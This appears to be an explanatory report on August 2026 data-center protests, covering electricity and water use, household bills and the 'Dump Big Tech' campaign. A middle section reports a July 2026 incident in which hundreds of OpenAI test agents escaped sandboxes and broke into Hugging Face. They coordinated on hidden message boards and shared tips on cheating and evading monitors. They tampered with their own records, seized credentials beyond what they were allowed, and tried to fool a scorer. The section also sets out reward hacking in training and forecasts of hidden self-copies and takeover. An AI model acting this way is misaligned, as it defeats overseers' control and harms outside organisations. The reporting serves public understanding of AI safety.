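### How much electricity data centers use

US data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills.) The researchers expect data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the total, with a full range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

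The researchers start with forecasts of how many servers and AI chips companies will buy, and work out how many will be running each year. They multiply those numbers by the average power that each type of machine draws, then add the electricity for cooling and the rest of the building. When they assumed that servers answering users' requests were busier and drew more power while idle, the 2030 estimate rose by about 20%. When they assumed that AI chips last four years instead of five, it fell by about 9%.

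The forecast covers all data centers except those that mine cryptocurrency, so it includes the ones that handle email, video and banking. It assumes current trends continue and does not model new regulations or a shortage of grid power, either of which could make the real figure lower.

*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a similar forecast of 9% to 17% for the share in 2030. The low figure assumes that companies finish most of the data centers now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. One forecast is based on counting machines and the other on counting projects, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring.

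Data centers also accounted for half of all new US electricity demand in 2025, according to *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026). Smith and colleagues calculate a share of about a third for 2024 to 2030, because grid planners expect other uses to grow quickly too. The protesters are right that data centers need a great deal of new electricity, but even without new data centers, utilities would have to supply much more than they do now.

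### The Pacific Northwest and Washington State

Decades ago, planners overestimated electricity demand in the Northwest and utilities invested in power plants that the region did not need, a mistake that it "is still paying for today", according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Ninth Power Plan* (2026). Congress created the council in 1980 to plan the electricity supply for Washington, Oregon, Idaho and western Montana.

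The council released that draft on Thursday 13 August 2026, the day before the Bellevue protest. According to *Federal council recommends big push for more Northwest electricity generation* (Samayoa, 2026), the draft recommends adding 11 gigawatts of generation by 2032. The region took a decade to add its last 10 gigawatts. Data centers are the largest source of near-term growth in electricity demand and will need about 4 more gigawatts by 2030.

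Other forecasts are lower. The consulting firm E3 (2026) expects data centers to add about 1.9 gigawatts of average demand by 2030. E3 studied the need for new supply for 22 of the region's utilities and found that much of it has causes other than data centers, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026). Population and economic growth are raising demand, and utilities have been slow to replace retired coal plants. Even with modest data center growth, E3 expects the region to be 9 gigawatts short by 2030.

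Forecasters disagree mostly about how many of the announced data centers will be built. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Technical Appendix F* describes three forecasts. The high one uses utilities' own mid-range forecasts or counts every announced project. The medium one assumes growth continues at the pace of the past four years or, for utilities with no history of data centers, that 80% of the demand they project appears. The low one uses utilities' low forecasts where they exist, and otherwise either 40% of their projections or the slower average growth rate of the past eight years.

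Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, set up a group in 2025 to study how this growth would affect the state. Its 33 members included Amazon, Microsoft, utilities, unions, environmental groups and the Yakama Nation. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025) cites an earlier projection by the council that data centers and chip factories could add 2,200 average megawatts of demand across the region by 2030, or 4,800 if growth is high. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year. The region's total use has ranged from 19,500 to 22,500 average megawatts since 2008, so the lower projection would add about a tenth and the higher one more than a fifth.

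Washington's own share is harder to calculate because the forecasts cover utility territories, some of which cross state lines. EPRI (2026) ranks Virginia first and Oregon second among states by the share of their electricity that goes to data centers, with Washington in the top ten.

Washington also has less choice than most states about where new electricity comes from, because state law requires a carbon-neutral supply by 2030 and entirely renewable or zero-carbon electricity by 2045. The workgroup found that the system is already so constrained that any large new use makes it harder to meet those targets and keep power affordable. This suggests that the climate groups' complaint is more about competition for a limited supply of clean power than about the emissions of any one data center.

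### How a data center can raise or lower household bills

A utility has to recover its costs from its customers. Some costs, such as fuel, rise with the amount of electricity it sells. Others, such as poles and substations, stay about the same. A new data center adds to the costs but also pays a bill, so its effect on households depends on which is larger:

change in each household's yearly bill = (costs the data center adds − what it pays) ÷ number of households

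In an invented example, a utility's only customers are 100,000 households. It spends $150 million a year to serve them, so each household pays $1,500. A data center then connects to the grid and adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, with $80 million for its electricity and $20 million for the grid upgrade it needs.

Suppose the data center pays for all of its electricity but only half of the upgrade, or $90 million a year. The households cover the missing $10 million, or $100 each, and their bills rise to $1,600. If it pays $105 million instead, the extra $5 million goes toward the poles and substations the utility needs anyway, and household bills fall by $50 to $1,450.

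The data center might also close after a few years. The utility would then stop buying electricity for it but would still owe $20 million a year on the upgrade. Unless the contract makes the company keep paying, each household would owe another $200. Economists call equipment like this a stranded asset. The Northwest had the same problem with its unneeded power plants.

A data center can also raise costs that don't appear on its bill. When it increases demand in the regional power market, especially at peak times, every utility that buys there may pay more. If the utility in the example buys $50 million of electricity for its households and the market price rises by 10%, the households owe another $5 million. That would cancel their saving in the case where the data center pays $105 million.

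Studies of actual prices have found both increases and decreases. According to Bove, Bloomberg found that wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in residential neighborhoods near data centers. But *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that inflation-adjusted average retail prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024.

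Those findings can both be true. Wholesale prices are what utilities pay for power, and make up only part of a household's bill. Bloomberg looked at particular neighborhoods, while Wiser and colleagues compared whole states. An average price can also fall because it now includes a big customer paying a low industrial rate, even if no household pays less. Bove notes that in most of the country, storm damage to the grid and utilities' other investments have probably raised bills more than data centers have.

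The results from 2019 to 2024 may not hold in Washington over the next few years. New customers lower rates most easily when a utility has spare capacity, because they help pay for equipment that already exists. The Northwest has little spare capacity left and needs to build quickly. A new data center there is therefore more likely to raise other customers' bills, unless its contract covers the cost of what utilities have to build.

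Washington's workgroup recorded the data center industry's commitment to cover "the full cost of service", and OpenAI and Microsoft have both publicly promised to cover the energy costs of their data centers. How much these promises protect households depends on which costs they include. A company could pay for all the electricity it uses and still leave other customers paying for part of a grid upgrade or facing higher market prices for power.

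Utilities and regulators can place data centers in a separate customer class with its own rates, charge them in advance for new connections, and require long contracts with financial guarantees in case they leave. The workgroup's members disagreed about whether Washington's existing tools were sufficient, but a majority recommended that the state make data centers cover the full costs they add to the energy system.

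Data centers have also lowered tax rates in Quincy and East Wenatchee, in eastern Washington, by raising the total value of taxable property, and they have helped pay for public infrastructure there. Power the Future says that data centers bring Loudoun County, Virginia, $890 million in taxes a year and save the average homeowner about $3,000. But the taxes stay mostly in the host community, while higher power prices can spread across a region. A household in Seattle could pay more for electricity because of a data center in Quincy and get none of the tax benefit.

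### Water: small nationally, sometimes large locally

Data centers use water directly when they evaporate it to cool their machines, and indirectly through the power plants that supply them. In the 2024 edition of its report, Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and about 211 billion indirectly. Americans withdraw more than 300 billion gallons from rivers, lakes and wells every day for all purposes. Much of that water is later returned to its source, so comparing it with the water data centers consume somewhat understates their share. Even so, their direct use is a very small part of the national total.

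This supports the industry's reply, as Reuters summarized it, that its water use is less significant than that of other industries. Direct water use also won't necessarily grow as fast as electricity use, because some cooling systems evaporate very little water, though they often need more electricity. In spring 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google described plans or new technology that they said would sharply reduce the water their data centers need.

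A national total is a poor guide to the effect on a particular river or town, though. The data center that people protested in Imperial County could use 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, which already has too little water for everyone who depends on it. That is about as much as 2,400 homes using 300 gallons a day each. A large city could supply that fairly easily, but a small town might need new pipes or wells. Its residents would then bear the cost unless the company paid, as with an upgrade to the electricity grid.

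Washington's workgroup similarly found that direct water needs "can be substantial", depending on a data center's size and cooling system. A data center can also discharge pollutants, warm streams, and strain a town's treatment plant. The effect in any one place is hard to check without figures from the companies. The workgroup's draft recommendations from October 2025, published by the Washington Department of Revenue (2025), would have required data centers to report their daily water use to the state once a year.

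In the Northwest, demand for electricity also affects rivers because much of the power comes from dams. Water that operators spill over a dam to help young salmon reach the sea doesn't generate electricity, so a tighter power supply makes spilling more expensive. The same draft encouraged the regional power council to adopt fish managers' advice on spill and reservoir levels before writing its next plan.

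## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

The Bellevue protesters sang about the break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents went there because some of those datasets contain material for testing AI.

### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems from the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.ai also use it, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026). In each problem, a model receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit that particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag.

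AI companies run such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The public versions of OpenAI's models block many requests for help with hacking. When it admitted the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left some of these blocks off because the test would otherwise have understated what the models could do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

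With the safeguards reduced, a lot depended on the sandboxes, but they failed to keep the agents off the internet or apart from one another.

The choice of problems made the incident worse. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30% to 40% of the problems may have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents rarely gave up, even when a problem looked impossible, and that some took bigger risks the longer they worked. Of the problems that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

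The intrusion lasted from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July. The agents started by using an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base. By Saturday they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by Sunday they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Its staff had first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines.

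At first, OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. On 21 July the company publicly admitted that its own models were responsible.

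### What the protesters could have known on 14 August

By the day of the protest, OpenAI had said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker, most of which failed.

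The protesters could also have known that the agents worked together. OpenAI staff speaking at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August described the agents' improvised message board. Five days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company had taken weeks to notice agents using a message board to swap ideas for cheating.

Nobody outside the investigation knew how many agents there were until 26 August, 12 days after the protest, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR and Redwood Research published an outside report. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then people had believed that "one or two agents" were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking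 incident* (2026), so the protest's crowd in matching vests was closer to what had happened than the common belief at the time.

The attack involved two models and 700 agents, each a separate running copy of one of the models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 95% of those in the attack (roughly 665) were copies of the research prototype, and about 5% (roughly 35) were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face recorded 17,600 individual actions, so if its record is complete, each attacking agent took about 25 on average.

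The August reports also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. In July, OpenAI said they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any problem. But they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was using did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

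### The damage

The agents gained access to several of Hugging Face's credentials and a limited set of its internal data. The only customer-facing data they compromised were five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets on its site or the software it distributes.

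Hugging Face said it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not distinguish stray test code from real malicious software, according to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said that none of this affected its customers' data.

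The agents' own behavior limited some of the harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noted that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The choice of target also limited the harm. Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more harm.

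### How much the outside investigators could see

Much of the detail comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

OpenAI limited the investigators to studying the period from 26 June through 13 July. That left out the first message boards, which agents had set up during training in May, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. They could not run the research prototype themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they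 marked in the text.

The investigators also had far more text than they could read themselves, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the transcripts, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

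The count of 1,200 agents is probably close to right. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

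Critics thought OpenAI had too much say over the review. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, the professor who had spoken outside OpenAI's headquarters in March, said that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate or lose their access. This is a good reason to want investigators whom the company cannot choose, but a weaker reason to distrust these findings, most of which embarrassed OpenAI.

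### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." But Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought "rogue" fit as long as it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, and not that the model had developed malicious goals.

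The instructions support Hobbhahn's view. Each agent was told to use only the intended weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Before or during the attack, many agents also wrote reasoning that described it as unauthorized or unethical. One agent stopped because of this concern, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Forlini's suggestion that the models might not have registered their work as cheating was reasonable in July but is hard to defend after August.

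Other observers told Booth that the break-in was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave the strongest warning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Hundreds of agents had cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them. Some had ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the group, and some had tampered with the records of their own actions. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be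 able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Those copies could recruit newer models and eventually control the company's work.

The best evidence for Cotra's view is that some agents stopped working on their own problems and started collecting access and credentials for the group. But the 50% is an impression, not a measurement on a defined scale, and the later steps are a forecast. Nothing in the transcripts shows agents planning for anything beyond the test. The tampering investigators found consisted of small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at the people at OpenAI. Cotra acknowledged that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thought that future ones might.

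Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thinks that talk of machine intent excuses OpenAI and makes its products look unstoppable. Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer who has also audited nuclear systems. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026), she called such talk "a very convenient framing" and argued that OpenAI had trained models to hack and to cooperate, given them an impossible task in an insecure environment, and failed to watch them. She said that a nuclear reaction can also get out of control, but nobody concludes from this that the plant is intelligent.

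By OpenAI's own account, the company had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

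Khlaaf also doubts that the agents' messages reveal much about intent. She suggested that a model that has learned from old hacker forums will write like a hacker, and the investigators did not have the system logs. Her warning against reading feelings or loyalty into phrases about the "collective" is fair, but it doesn't change what the agents did, much of which Hugging Face recorded independently.

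Khlaaf's argument is strongest on who was responsible. Ordinary precautions would very likely have prevented the break-in or cut it short, and OpenAI chose not to take them. But poor containment better explains how the agents got out than why so many tried to, against their instructions. OpenAI concedes both failures. It found that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that helped produce the prototype, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is a fairly mundane cause that doesn't require malice, but better sandboxes alone wouldn't remove it.

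The pink vests fit the loss-of-control view because they portray the agents as escapees celebrating. Khlaaf would probably dislike that. But the song was addressed to OpenAI, and it works equally well as a joke about the company's carelessness.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Other companies also had incidents to disclose, and most of these were public before 14 August. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorized access during internal use. A researcher found out when the model sent an email while the researcher was having lunch in a park. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least sometimes.

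OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organizations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the test environment to the internet, so they did not have to break out of it. On 4 August the British institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta had also disclosed an incident by 10 August, when The Philadelphia Inquirer listed it with the others.

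After the protest, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, compared with the six days OpenAI had given its investigators. It also gave METR access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents.

In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan reported that independent researchers had counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. No US law required the company to disclose it, though the EU's AI Act may have. The European Commission said it had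 received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

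## The "Dump Big Tech" actions of August 2026

The Bellevue protesters based their joke on the Hugging Face break-in, but they took their slogan and timing from "Dump Big Tech", a national campaign mostly about data centers and political donations. The campaign asked US politicians to break with large technology companies and refuse their money. Its best-documented protests took place from Saturday 8 August to Friday 14 August 2026.

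### The organizers and their demands

People's Action Institute, a national network of grassroots groups, called for the protests together with the Athena Coalition, which formed to oppose Amazon's power, and Make the Road States, which organizes immigrants and working-class people. In a newsletter the week before, People's Action said "others" were also taking part but did not name them.

The newsletter accused elected officials of letting tech companies profit from data centers that run on fossil fuels while households pay higher utility rates. It also accused the companies of using AI to take away jobs and undermine teachers, helping the government track people, and spending hundreds of millions of dollars to buy elections. During the week itself, People's Action added that people were "rationing water" so that data centers could use it. This claim is misleading for the country as a whole,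 though closer to the truth in a few dry places.

The organizers chose August because Congress is in recess then and its members are mostly back in their districts. A year earlier, during a fight over the federal budget, People's Action had described the recess as "a narrow window" to pressure them. The recess mattered more in 2026 because the midterm elections were less than three months away and many candidates were still working out what to say about data centers. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a primary for a House seat in Michigan that August, told Keith that a year before "data centers weren't on our radar". Voters kept bringing them up, and they became a key part of Lawrence's platform.

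Both newsletters invited readers to "host or attend an event" but named no bill to pass or pledge to sign, which left local groups to decide whom to confront and what to ask for. Many already had their own campaigns. In an update, Andrea Marta, the network's chief of organizing, credited one member group with stopping a data center in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and two others with helping to win a tax on tech companies' advertising revenue in Illinois. PUSH Buffalo, a New York member, held a "Dump Big Tech" rally against very large data centers in that state.

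As a result, the protests had varied targets. Stephanie Jordan and Mary Armas, two activists who took part, described several of them in *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, published by In These Times on 14 September. Their article is the source for the turnout figures below, except the one for Washington, D.C.

| Date | Place | Target | Main complaint | Turnout |
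|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Ypsilanti, Michigan | A planned university computing center | Pollution, security and nuclear weapons research | More than 100 |
| 10 August | Washington, D.C. | OpenAI's lobbying office | Political money, jobs and water | More than 30 |
| 12 August | Hazleton, Pennsylvania | Rep. Rob Bresnahan (Republican) | Data centers and tech donations | Dozens |
| 12 August | New York City | Palantir | Its work for immigration enforcement | More than 300 |
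| 13 August | Union County, New Jersey | Rep. Tom Kean Jr. (Republican) | Donations from AI companies | "Scores" |
| 14 August | Bellevue, Washington | OpenAI's engineering office | Data centers, energy and the AI race | Not reported |

### The occupation of OpenAI's lobbying office

The Washington protest was the most confrontational of the six. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, organized it with QuitGPT. Beforehand, the two groups and the Young Democratic Socialists of America held a training on how students could organize against "tech companies propping up authoritarianism", according to Common Dreams (2026).

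On Monday 10 August, more than 30 students went to the Gallup Building, a few blocks from the White House, where OpenAI has a lobbying office that it calls "The Workshop". They occupied the front lobby, unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held up signs such as "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Police arrested 13 of them at 2:30 p.m., after about two hours.

The number of arrests is one of the firmer facts about the campaign because it doesn't depend on the organizers' account. According to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), the police incident report gives the same figure as Sunrise and lists the offense as unlawful entry. Officers took seven of the students to one police station, four to another and two to a third.

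"My friends chose to risk arrest to bring the fight to OpenAI," said Raya Gupta, a student organizer who was there. Gupta said their generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water, or any power in politics "since our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, argued that tech companies know their data centers are unpopular and so have to spend millions on "legalized bribes" to prevent regulation.

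A lobbying office was a logical place to say this. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had lobbied to stop states from writing their own AI rules, and for legal immunity when someone uses AI to cause mass deaths. Neither Common Dreams nor Wilkins reported which senator the students thought OpenAI had bought, or what they thought it had given the senator.

### Leading the Future and the limits of refusing money

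Much of the anger about political spending focused on Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped found. Common Dreams reported that it was projected to spend $200 million on the midterms, but did not say who made the projection. That would average about $425,000 for each of the roughly 470 House and Senate races, though a super PAC can spend far more on a few close races and nothing on the rest. Jordan and Armas wrote that the industry was spending in general elections and in both parties' primaries.

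Refusing such money is harder for politicians than the slogan suggests, because a super PAC can't give to candidates. It pays for its own advertisements for or against them, and can't legally coordinate them with a campaign. A candidate can publicly ask Leading the Future to stay out of a race, but the group doesn't have to comply.

Candidates can refuse direct contributions, but these are much smaller. The marchers in Union County objected that Kean had taken "thousands of dollars" from AI companies. Companies may not give to congressional candidates, so this money would have to come from individual employees or from committees funded by the companies' staff or shareholders. Such a committee can normally give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. If every member of Congress returned every such check, most of the $200 million would still be available for advertisements. A public refusal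 could still matter as a signal to voters, and would make welcoming a super PAC's help more awkward for a candidate.

### The rallies in Hazleton, New York and Union County

In Hazleton, protesters gathered outside Bresnahan's office and asked the congressman to oppose more data centers in Pennsylvania and reject contributions from tech billionaires such as Peter Thiel. Protesters also rallied that day at the New York office of Palantir, the data analysis company Thiel co-founded. They wanted Congress to take a stand against Palantir for profiting from deportations. Marchers in Union County also objected to surveillance technology that immigration agents use, and to chatbots that they said were harming young people.

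Bresnahan's message soon partly matched the protesters' first demand. By 10 September, he was running a television advertisement about a bill to give towns more control over whether companies can build data centers, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Rob Bresnahan campaigns on data center limits while investing in industry*. The year before, he had called data centers potential "catalysts for economic growth". CBS News also found that he still held investments in companies that stood to gain from the industry's growth.

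A rally by a few dozen people is unlikely to explain the change. Bresnahan had plenty of reason to shift anyway, with an election coming and polls showing wide opposition to data centers. The bill also falls short of the opposition the protesters had asked for, because it leaves the decision to towns, some of which may approve data centers.

### Ypsilanti's moratorium and whether the rally deserves credit

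The Ypsilanti rally appears to have the strongest claim to a result. *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* (Gault, 2026) reported that on 18 August, ten days after the rally, the board of Ypsilanti Township voted unanimously to halt new "major electric utility infrastructure" for 180 days. Jordan and Armas wrote that local officials "were moved to stand with the community" after public pushback.

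The dispute is over a $1.2 billion computing center that the University of Michigan wants to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The university describes it as a center for research on medicine, climate science, energy and national security, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti data center fight continues after township meeting* (2026). Los Alamos has confirmed that it will use the center for nuclear weapons research. Neither institution is a tech company, so "Dump Big Tech" was an odd slogan. The rally's request that Congress support local governments against powerful institutions fit the dispute better.

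The township board already opposed the project before the rally. On 31 March it passed a resolution declaring "strong opposition" to the project anywhere in the township, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. In April, local officials imposed a one-year moratorium on supplying water to data centers. The university called the moratorium "discriminatory" and threatened to fight it in court. At a meeting on 16 June, board members promised to resist "to our very last breath", which 404 Media quoted in the title of *We Will Fight to Our Very Last Breath*. They renewed the promise before a large crowd on 15 July.

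Around 10 August, between the rally and the vote, the university announced that it had settled on a 144-acre site on Textile Road. *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center* (Gardner, 2026) presented the proposed moratorium as the township's answer to that announcement. The local radio reporter Meerschaert (2026) wrote in *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* that the vote came "on the heels of" the university's decision. The board would very likely have voted the same way without the rally.

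The longer campaign is more likely to have influenced the board. The university and the laboratory announced their plan in December 2024, according to CounterPunch's *How to Stop a Data Center* (2026), an account by activists. That was 20 months before the rally, so Jordan and Armas slightly exaggerate when they describe "two years" of opposition. In September 2025, the university banned six protesters, one of them dressed as a robot, from its campus after an open house about the project. That fall, activists used a sukkah, a hut for the Jewish holiday of Sukkot, as a protest tent. A photograph of it appears in 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*.

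But the officials had their own grievance. The township's lawyer, Doug Winters, said they learned the full scope of the project only in July 2025, after the university had bought some of the land. They might have turned against it even if fewer residents had complained.

The vote also gave the township less power than the word "moratorium" suggests. Township supervisor Brenda Stumbo said the university doesn't need local planning approval or building permits (LeClaire, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium*). The township therefore targeted the center's outside supplies, first water and then electricity. The center would use about 50 megawatts at first and eventually 100, and the utility DTE Energy would have to build a substation for it. In the moratorium, the township asked power companies to spend the 180 days studying noise and the effects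 on their existing customers. If that period began on the day of the vote, it ends in mid-February 2027.

The university argues that the center would use less than a tenth of the electricity of a typical commercial data center. At the center's full size, that would be true only if a typical data center used more than 1,000 megawatts, which is closer to the giant projects now being planned than to most existing data centers. New York's statewide pause on large data centers applies to any above 50 megawatts.

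One member of Congress took the township's side that week. In a letter of 12 August, the Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell (2026) told the university that its first two public events had not been real town halls, and demanded "genuine, two-way community dialogue" at the third. The rally had asked Congress for something close to this, though Dingell's office was responding to the university's plans for the event. At the town hall on 9 September, the crowd cursed and insulted the officials on the panel, according to Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026). The university did not drop the project.

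### How large the campaign was

Organizers and participants supplied all the national figures. In a joint statement to Wilkins, the organizers of the Washington protest said the campaign reached "more than 20 states". Most of the protests in the table had not happened yet, so that number described what groups had planned. A month later, Jordan and Armas wrote that "more than a thousand" people had joined "more than 40 actions". The figures are compatible, at about two protests per state, but nobody seems to have published a full list to check them against.

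If both of the later figures are close to the true totals, the average protest drew about 25 people. The five protests with reported turnouts drew roughly 500 of the thousand people, more than half in New York. The other 35 or so would then have averaged around 15 each. The Bellevue protest may have been about that size, though this is only a guess from the average.

The conservative protests of 18 July were larger by most measures, with more than three times as many events in about twice as many states. Their attendance is also uncertain, but even the low estimate of 1,700 is well above a thousand. "Dump Big Tech" was also smaller than People's Action's own protests the previous summer against cuts to social programs, which by the group's count drew thousands of people in more than 80 cities.

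The July and August campaigns had more in common than their politics would suggest. HumansFirst's Amy Kremer told Axios that politicians in Washington were ignoring conservative voters and "doing the bidding of big tech". Apart from the reference to conservatives, her complaint resembled People's Action's messaging. The main difference was that the August organizers targeted campaign money itself, while the July protesters mostly asked data center developers for better terms.

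### How Bellevue fitted in

As elsewhere in the campaign, local groups in Bellevue took the national slogan and picked a nearby target. They went to a company instead of a politician, as did the protesters in Washington and New York. QuitGPT helped organize both protests at OpenAI's offices, and people entered the lobby at each. Only the Washington students are known to have stayed until police removed them.

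The Bellevue protest differed from the others in its subject. In New York and Washington, even the protesters who targeted companies talked about Congress. The song in Bellevue was about AI agents that had escaped from a test, and GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (2026) does not mention any demand on an elected official. Neither of the People's Action newsletters mentions AI escaping human control. Jordan and Armas wrote, "We are not afraid of AI or technology," though anyone who takes the Hugging Face break-in seriously as a warning has some reason to be afraid.

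The organizers could have kept closer to the slogan without leaving Bellevue. They could have protested at city hall and asked the mayor and city council to stop courting AI companies.

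## How the protest was received, and what research says about such tactics

GeekWire quoted two mocking reactions to the Bellevue protest. The New York Post called it "cringeworthy", and an X user said it was possibly "the most unserious protest of all time". GeekWire itself compared the singers to "a community acting troupe", but argued that national coverage was a win in itself because it drew attention to the protesters' concerns.

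### What the coverage conveyed

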